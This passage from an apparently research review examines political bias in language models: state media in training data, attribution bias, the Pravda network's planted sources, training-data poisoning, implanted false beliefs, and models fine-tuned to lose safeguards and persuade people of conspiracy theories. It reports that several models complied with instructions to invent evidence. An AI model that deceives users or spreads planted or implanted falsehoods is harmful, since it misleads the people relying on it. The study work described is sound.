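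Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96. The two teams studied different post-training data, but their choice of questions may explain more of the difference. Ceron and colleagues asked about eight broad policies on which the left takes predictable sides, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with the 32 court cases that Xu and colleagues used.

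A model that matched the survey would not be neutral in every sense either. If it supported the ruling on religious gatherings 54% of the time, it would reflect public opinion, but the survey doesn't show which reading of the Constitution is better.

### State-coordinated text

A government can influence training data without contacting the companies that build models. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this, mainly in China, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They call this text "state-coordinated" and avoid "propaganda" because people use that word to attack media they oppose.

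The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages from the Chinese Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the dataset, so state-coordinated matches were 41 times as common. That comparison counts only Wikipedia's own pages but includes copies of state text on other sites. When the researchers also matched Wikipedia's text wherever it appeared, state-coordinated matches were 12 times as common.

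Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so labelling training text by web address would miss most of them, while a search for shared wording could find them. But a match doesn't prove that a page endorses the state's view. Most of the documents shared only some passages with the state's text, and a critical article might quote an official statement at length.

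The researchers checked whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first half of 20-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

The next experiment tested cause and effect. The researchers gave Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, further training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

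- news that the government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years;
- ordinary web pages that did not match the state-coordinated articles.

Every version then received the same post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the researchers asked each version in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web pages answered yes, as the original model had. The version trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

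Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers across languages, assuming that a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

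The pattern extended to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable than its English one 75% of the time for countries with the tightest media control and 54% of the time for those with the freest press.

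These models are now old, but Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026 and found that every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. Newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases.

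All these comparisons measure favourability, not accuracy. If a Chinese answer praises a railway that the government built and the English answer leaves it out, the Chinese answer counts as more favourable, even though both may be accurate.

### Training text or post-training

A model's politics might come from its pretraining text, from post-training by its developer, or from both. The two sources need different remedies. A developer could rewrite the example conversations used in post-training in weeks, but changing the politics of a trillion words of web text is much harder.

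Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that post-training isn't the only cause of models' political lean, because the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions. But this evidence comes from one family of models, and base models answer political questions inconsistently. Xu and colleagues can't separate the effect of post-training from that of earlier training because all eight of their models had already gone through both.

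Waight and colleagues' training experiment is the strongest evidence that text alone can change a model's politics. Since every version had the same post-training, the differences between versions must come from the added documents. The comparison with ordinary web pages also rules out the possibility that any Chinese text would have had the same effect. But the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to outweigh them. The experiment therefore can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

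The comparison across languages is weaker evidence about the cause. Ordinary Chinese writers may view their government more favorably than English-speaking writers do, even without the influence of state media. Post-training might also differ between languages. The researchers could rule out the possibility that models are more positive about everything in some languages, because the pattern across countries did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to publish more online, so press freedom may not fully explain the pattern. A developer could also remove the language gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it, even though the state's text would remain in the training data.

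The language gap is also a poor measure of bias in models that favour a government in every language. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias inherited from training data and state restrictions on developers, and notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Either the data or the restrictions could explain DeepSeek's answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about developers everywhere. Where a company is based affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once, so their effects are hard for outsiders to separate.

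A developer could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by training four small models, two on text with a large share of state-coordinated articles and two on text with almost none. Within each pair, developers from one country would post-train one model, and developers from another country would post-train the other. Comparing the four would show how much each stage contributed to a slant, and whether post-training removes the slant or only hides it in the languages where developers test most.

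### When a model knows who is speaking

Telling a model about a source's politics may introduce a new bias. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale measured models' agreement with short texts, first with no author named and then with a real or false attribution. The University of Zurich reports that agreement fell sharply when the supposed author was "a person from China", even if the argument was logical. In one case described in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence dropped from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

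Michele Loi, who wrote that paper, suspected that models were reacting to the fit between speaker and argument, not just to the speaker. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. An argument for keeping the limit scored 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD, and the model's response described the argument as inconsistent with her party's usual stance. An argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets, because the model treated his change of mind as evidence that the case must be strong. An unexpected position therefore lowered one score and raised the other. The model gave these ratings one after another in the same conversation, so earlier answers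 may have affected later ones.

Loi then ran a larger study, registering the design in advance and requesting each rating separately. The study gathered 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy under the names of the anti-war group CODEPINK and the College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
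|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The effect of the name depended on what the argument said. The gap between the names was 0.28 in one row and almost zero in the other. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain this, because it would have produced about the same gap in both rows. Nor can a difference in quality between the arguments, even combined with such a dislike, because the better argument would have scored higher by the same amount under both names.

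Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects of this kind on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed only small ones. The study had no ratings without a source, so it is unclear whether the model marked CODEPINK down or the Republicans up. A rule of penalising anyone who departs from their political side doesn't explain every result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German groups differently although Loi had placed both on the same side of the debate.

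### Rules for weighing a source

One remedy would be to hide the source and have models judge every argument on its merits. Loi accepts this for a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, but not for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as a newspaper's report that a minister took bribes.

A source's politics can make a claim more believable when the claim hurts the source's own side. Suppose a newspaper that supports party A publishes 90% of the true bribery stories it hears about party B and 30% of the false ones, but only 30% of the true stories and 1% of the false ones about party A. If a story is equally likely to be true or false before publication, publication multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.3 = 3 for party B and by 0.3/0.01 = 30 for party A. A published story is then 75% likely to be true if it is about party B and 97% likely if it is about party A. This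 calculation doesn't apply if the paper never published the story and someone forged its name on a web page.

Loi therefore wants models to assess three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really made the argument. It might be reasonable for GPT-6 Sol to rate CODEPINK as an unlikely author of the national-security argument, but that doesn't justify scoring the argument lower. When an argument combines logic with factual claims, a model should check the logic without regard to the speaker and use the source only to weigh claims it can't check.

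These norms belong to what Loi calls an epistemic constitution, a published set of rules for how a model forms and expresses its judgements. People could inspect the rules, challenge them and have them revised. A rule belongs in the constitution if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting search for truth could reasonably reject it. One proposed rule requires models to distinguish what they learned in training from what they inferred or retrieved. Another requires judgements to stay the same when only the wording of a question changes. A safeguard also requires a model to base its expectations of a speaker on documented commitments, not stereotypes, so it could not assume that a person from China supports the Chinese government.

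Loi thinks no one can write good enough fixed rules in advance, because how much someone loses by breaking with their own side varies so much between people and situations. Loi accepts that two models following the same constitution might therefore reach different conclusions. A defender of fixed rules could reply that this flexibility makes bias hard to prove. If a model gives a conservative speaker less credit than a progressive one, its developer can always say that the circumstances differed. A cruder rule would lead to more mistakes, but outsiders could check whether the model had followed it. Loi leaves open how to turn the principles into standards that auditors can apply, and whether current training methods could make models follow them.

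### Who should assign political labels

Small decisions about method can change how a source is labelled. To check their classifier, Ceron and colleagues labelled 94 popular American news outlets using articles that people had rated individually. Two experts had scored each article from very left to very right, and an undergraduate had settled their disagreements. An outlet counted as left-leaning if it had more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, even if it had only three left-leaning articles, two right-leaning ones and 95 neutral ones. Under this rule, 74 outlets were left-leaning and 20 were right-leaning.

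Using language models as judges is inexpensive but partly circular, since the models may share the slant they are supposed to detect. On human-rated news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the ones it missed as neutral. A left-leaning model that treated left-leaning text as neutral would produce this pattern, but the left-leaning articles may also have been subtler. The classifier's instructions also defined left and right by the positions of American Democrats and Republicans, so a view that most Danish parties share could count as left-wing.

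Governments have an interest in how their own media and their critics look. Developers know the most about the training data, but they have products to sell and may need the goodwill of those governments. Rating services are more independent, but one that covers American newspapers well may know little about Kazakh ones.

Separate labels for each meaning of neutrality would help, because each requires different evidence. Ownership, funding and government scripting are matters of record, so a developer could publish the documents behind a label such as "state-controlled" and let anyone correct it. Faithfulness to the evidence should be rated subject by subject, as part of the reliability ratings. Balance is the most contested meaning, and a panel drawn from several political sides and countries would be better placed to judge it than any single organisation.

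Ceron and colleagues doubt that complete neutrality is possible, because giving every opinion an equal chance would mean making room for defences of Nazism. They argue for documenting what the training data contains instead of trying to balance it. A developer could do the same for the labels by publishing who rated each source, which definition they used, and how much they disagreed. If half the raters think a newspaper leans left and half don't, readers should see that split rather than an average that makes it look neutral.

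## Planted sources and imitated credibility

Rating a source is harder when someone has created it to fool the rating. Anyone can publish a website, so a government or company that wants chatbots to repeat a claim can plant it in the text they learn from or search. Unlike a model's owner, who has other ways to spread falsehoods, an outsider can only supply sources and hope that the model uses them.

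### How planted sources mislead

Suppose a supplement company runs 200 websites and uses them all to claim that magnesium stops leg cramps. A tool that counts agreeing websites would report 200 sources for the claim, although the company is the only one. A single publisher can therefore make any estimate based on counting agreement unreliable by repeating a claim on many sites.

The best-known example is the Pravda network. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes it as hundreds of fake news aggregators that have spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, largely through machine translation. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model. In *AI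 and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, explains that the network writes nothing original and republishes falsehoods from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An entry in the AI Incident Database calls the network highly centralised, so its sites are not independent sources.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) says that the network published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. Dividing 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims that NewsGuard has counted gives a similar figure, so NewsGuard may have wrongly assumed that every article repeats one of those claims.

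An outsider can also write about a subject on which little else exists, a gap researchers call a data void. In Sadeghi's example, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. This tactic defeats reliability ratings, which are most useful when there is a better source to prefer. Hansen didn't exist, so reputable newspapers had no earlier coverage of him. A model that judges sources by their agreement with the rest of its training text would have nothing to compare the story with.

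A chatbot may lack coverage of a topic that a newspaper subscriber could read about. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, an opinion piece, points out that many leading American news outlets charge for access or block AI software, while state-run outlets are free.

A third tactic is to imitate a credible publisher. Sadeghi describes Russian sites that posed as local American newspapers, with names like the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. According to a researcher cited in the article, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

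Imitation defeats estimates of the plausible source. In the earlier calculation, a cautious sentence with a confidence interval probably came from a journal, because journals were far more likely than forums to write one. But suppose an imitator writes such sentences just as often as journals do. By Bayes' rule,

P(journal | text) / P(imitator | text) = [P(text | journal) / P(text | imitator)] × [P(journal) / P(imitator)].

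The first ratio on the right is now 1, so the wording no longer helps distinguish imitations from real journal text, and only the priors matter. If imitators publish four pages for every page in a real journal, the text is four times as likely to come from an imitator as from a real journal.

Planted sites can also look more credible when respected sites link to them. DFRLab and its partner CheckFirst found Wikipedia articles that linked to the Pravda network. A rating system that treated such links as recommendations would score the network higher.

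### What reaches the training data

Waight and colleagues' experiment showed that government-scripted news can change a model's answers, but planted text first has to get into the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by DFRLab, reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up one page in 50,000. They could still be a large share of the archive's pages on an obscure subject.

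DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It used a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. It did the same with a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

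The test could not show whether the model had learned from the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's content is more recent. DFRLab also cautions that archived pages may never reach a model, because developers such as Meta remove duplicates and filter text for quality before training. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that site's content. DFRLab nevertheless states that training data has already been compromised, though its evidence on the Pravda network shows only that the pages are in an archive.

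Even when a model recites an article, it may have learned the text from a copy on another site. It might also answer that the article's claim is false if asked directly.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that an openly published set of filters removed the great majority of pages containing planted text in a simulation. But the filters also removed most similar pages without planted text, so they weren't recognising the planted text itself. The researchers then trained small models on text that included some planted praise for one company over a rival. The base models came to favour that company, but in the larger ones most of the effect disappeared after post-training. The experiment can't show whether the same would happen in commercial models, which are much larger still.

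Developers can also remove known sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. The process also filters Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses every view except the state's on some subjects.

### Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot that searches the web can cite an article the Pravda network published yesterday, even if its training data contained nothing from the network. Most chatbot audits either study this failure in web search or don't separate it from what the model learned in training. The distinction matters because an operator can block a website immediately, while removing a claim from a model's weights may require retraining.

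NewsGuard's audits drew wide attention to the problem. Sadeghi reports that in 2024 ten leading chatbots repeated stories from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time, often citing the network directly.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that deliberate seeding explains such results. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts, including five of NewsGuard's, to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 came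 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts about obscure claims found only in Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited the network because they could find no better sources.

With only 13 prompts, a different selection could have changed the 5% considerably. Data voids and deliberate seeding are also compatible explanations, since a planted source is most likely to succeed where it has no competition. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, likewise argues that these findings do not contradict NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material on all subjects, whereas someone trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but a chatbot can repeat the network's story about an invented pilot even if nobody planned to fill that gap.

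Later audits used very different questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used claims chosen because mainstream media had hardly covered them. The think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit named like a human rights group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Demos study, reports that 31% of the answers used the group's narratives without mentioning their origin.

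| Audit | Claims behind the questions | Answers that repeated or supported them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi) | Spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Some obscure, some widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos (InternetUA) | Spread by the Foundation to Battle Injustice | About 17% |
| GDI | Little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Taken from Kremlin propaganda | Under 10% |

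These figures don't all measure the same thing, because GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it then cast doubt on it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on such claims. Greene and Shapiro found even less alignment with the Kremlin on ordinary questions about Ukraine than on questions taken from propaganda. The risk therefore seems low for most users, but it is much higher for someone asking about a rumour that only planted sites have covered.

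In a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

Covert sites may also matter less than openly state-run ones. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. In 34.6% of their Russian answers and 4.0% of their Latvian ones, the assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions. Data voids don't explain this pattern well, because the citations were most common on well-documented topics. The citations also didn't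 increase before the election, so the researchers mainly attribute them to how the assistants select pages. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely mentioned a source's ties to the state.

### Filtering by source and by claim

NewsGuard has tested a remedy that uses two of its own commercial datasets. One rates 35,000 publishers, and the system uses it to exclude those that repeatedly publish false claims or take part in foreign influence operations. The other lists known false claims, and if a question or answer matches one, the model receives NewsGuard's correction. NewsGuard tried 30 prompts about Russian false claims on ten leading chatbots, which repeated the claims 20% of the time. The system using both datasets repeated none.

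This test was probably too easy. The false claims appear to have come from the same list that supplied the corrections, so the model may have been given the right answer each time. The result therefore doesn't show how the system would handle a falsehood that nobody has checked yet. Thirty prompts is also a small sample. If the system answered each prompt once and had a true failure rate of 5%, it would still get a perfect score about one time in five. NewsGuard also applied both filters together, so the test can't show how much the publisher ratings contributed.

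Other evidence suggests that filtering by source achieves little on its own. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable sites instead. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and only one of 34 with it. But the numbers of answers that agreed with the false claim, 10 and 13, were too close to show a difference.

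Narratives found on propaganda sites also appear on respectable ones. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected 2,183 search results in nine languages on themes common in Russian propaganda. Human coders judged that 18% of all the documents, and about a fifth of those from news outlets, supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the supporting documents. Language models that read the text did better, although the smaller ones often mistook a document about a narrative for one that endorsed it. The human coders also had trouble with this distinction, and their agreement was only moderate.

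### Which methods would expose a planted source

Several provenance methods would make a planted claim look better supported than it is. OLMoTrace would list copies of the claim as separate documents, and it can't show that one organisation controls them. Searches by meaning can also find reworded copies, which look even more like independent reports. A check for whether pages support the claim would count every page that states it, including the planted ones.

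Source tags would name the planted sites correctly, but readers might trust a name like the "Flagstaff Post". A reliability rating would help if someone had already investigated the site. A new site should be rated "unknown", because giving it an average score would reward whoever created it.

Influence estimates could show how much planted pages affected a model's answers, but only if someone groups the copies correctly. Grouping them by website would not be enough for a network with hundreds of websites. Everything under one owner's control would have to count as a single source, and identifying what the owner controls requires investigating the network, because that information can't be obtained from the model.

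Tracing a claim through its citations, as Forethought proposes, is better suited to the problem because it tries to find where each page got its information. GDI's test includes a small example of several pages sharing one source. The researchers asked whether Russia had captured Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. In one of its answers, Mistral simply stated that Russia had taken the village.

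Claude could trace the reports because it had just retrieved them. If it had learned the claim in training, it would have had no pages to compare. Even with retrieval, a record of links may be incomplete, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources.

Even when nobody can trace a claim to its origin, a system could warn readers about the topic. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) suggests flagging topics discussed mainly by little-known sources. This might have flagged the story of Jepp Hansen, but it would also flag true stories that only a small local newspaper has covered.

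## How source awareness could serve targeted misinformation

A chatbot's owner, or anyone who can retrain a copy of it, doesn't need to plant websites, because they can change the model directly. If the model also separates reliable sources from unreliable ones, and one party's sources from another's, its owner has controls that might spread false claims as easily as they improve answers. The worry rests on five premises:

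1. A provenance-aware model separates sources by reliability and political alignment.
2. Whatever separates the sources can serve to favour either side.
3. Knowing which sources an audience trusts helps to fit false claims to that audience.
4. This adds materially to what ordinary models already allow.
5. Readers and auditors do not gain enough from source awareness to offset what deceivers gain.

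If all five hold, developers have a reason not to build such models. If only the last one fails, the models would be risky but still worth having.

Misinformation here includes several harms. A supplement company's health chatbot, for example, could recommend magnesium for cramps in the sober style of a hospital leaflet, making a false claim sound as if it came from a trusted source. It could mislead with true statements by mentioning only the trials in which magnesium helped. Or it could add a note saying that the answer rests mainly on clinical trials when it actually came from the company's product pages. The first two are old tricks, but the third works only where people have learned to believe source notes.

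### Separating the sources

Current models separate reliable sources from unreliable ones only moderately well. Berglund and colleagues showed that models can learn which source is right more often, but no model that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could fully keep an untrustworthy document's content out of its summaries.

Even if a model is bad at acting on reliability, an owner who wants to use it to deceive doesn't have to rely on its judgement, because labels are available elsewhere. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, needed training text from five positions in American politics, from the progressive left to the conservative right. They collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians. To help place the politicians, they used a score that came from public records of whose bills each member of Congress co-sponsors,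 not from a language model.

A deceiver can also tolerate more mistakes in the labels than a reader can. A reader who relies on a wrong rating may take the wrong dose of a medicine, but an owner who wants to slant a chatbot's answers only needs the labels to be right more often than not.

### Turning the labels around

Suppose a system gives each source s a weight w_s, and the probability that it gives answer y to question x is

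p(y | x) = Σ w_s p(y | x, s),

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that source s would give that answer. An honest developer gives reliable sources large weights. The formula works just as well if the owner gives the large weights to unreliable ones.

Reversing a reliability rating would make a model's answers less accurate, but it wouldn't usually produce the particular claim that the company wants to spread. Reliable websites mostly agree on the right dose of magnesium, while unreliable ones may give many different wrong doses, so favouring the unreliable ones would produce a range of wrong doses. The reversal works well only for yes-or-no questions, which have just one wrong answer. Political labels would be more useful to an owner who wanted a particular slant, because sources on the same side tend to slant their coverage in the same direction.

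Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned three openly available models towards each of the study's five positions. Fine-tuning brought the models' answers much closer to those positions, while instructing a model to adopt a position made only a small difference. The same procedure and kind of labels could produce a centrist model or a partisan one, as the second premise predicts. But the tests, which included ranking political statements and voting on bills, measured what the models expressed, not whether it was false or convinced anyone.

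A model's owner can also train it to state a particular falsehood. Developers might want to control a model's beliefs for safety reasons, so Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how firmly models hold implanted beliefs in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generated documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to it under pressure.

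For most kinds of fact, it did both. When the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, it used the implanted facts only slightly less. In a four-turn debate, another model pointed out contradictions, but the fine-tuned model often defended the false fact with supporting details. A model that had only been told to accept the fact gave it up much more easily.

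False claims that contradict basic science were harder to implant. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model's internal representations of such claims also differed from those of genuine knowledge. A wrong dose of magnesium is more like the baking temperature than the law of gravity, so cross-examining a chatbot may not reveal that its owner has changed its answers about magnesium.

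Developers can train models to refuse to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to argue for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, complied at least 88% of the time.

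Such training restrains a model's users more than its owner, who can train the refusals away. In an earlier experiment, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had lost virtually all its safeguards through further training. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The standard version complied just as often, so its safeguards had done little to prevent this.

### Whether tailoring helps

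Tailoring arguments to the listener has mattered less than many people feared. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models had information about the person, such as their initial opinion, reasons for it, age and party. This tailoring added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no form of tailoring added more than one point.

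Other changes had larger effects, though some of them made the models less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 points, on a base of 8.3 | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Optimising openly available models for persuasion | +2.32 points, on a base of 7.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
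| Instruction to use invented information | −0.73 points, which could be chance | Inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points |

Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. Yet telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model that has to produce a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. On this account, the false claims result from the number of claims made and don't need to be tailored to the listener.

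Two other large studies had mostly similar results. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that models changed voters' views with relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries studied, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that work, notes that in the American experiment the effect was strongest when the model supported a candidate the participant had initially opposed.

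Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, confirmed that models can persuade people but found that telling them to use facts doesn't always make them more persuasive. In a survey experiment on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, conversations with models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information reduced its average effect on two issues from 17 points to 13.

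The evidence on tailoring is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

The third premise is about trusted sources, but Hackenburg and colleagues tailored their models' arguments to people's opinions and backgrounds. The closest evidence concerns trust in the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers showed people short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. The chatbot then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28% less effectively than those of people who had seen a neutral message. A deceiver might therefore be more persuasive by avoiding sources that an audience dislikes, but the experiment doesn't show that adding sources the audience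 likes would raise persuasion above the neutral level.

A chatbot may not need a source's credibility to persuade people. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) placed 407 people in an unfamiliar fictional situation and had an AI assistant argue against an expert's recommendations. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant has no information about them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whom an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory mostly credited its facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People may not know what persuaded them, but these accounts fit the experiments in which facts mattered more than tailoring.

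### Misleading people with the truth

Costello and colleagues show how far a model can mislead people without lying. In one experiment, an unguarded GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it, so on average it was not clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth. The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

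The increase did not disappear. Some of it may have come from the remaining false claims, but the researchers also think the model picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Rand similarly told AIhub that accurate claims in political arguments "can still mislead by omission".

Source awareness seems more useful for this kind of deception than for outright lying. GPT-4o needed no sources to invent false claims for conspiracy theories. But a newspaper that reports bribery mainly when party A is involved would give an owner true stories to use against that party, and a label identifying the paper's slant would help the owner find them.

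### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject. A chatbot owner who wants to secretly influence the public has to wait for the subject to come up or risk raising it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested secret persuasion on 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot built by the researchers. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

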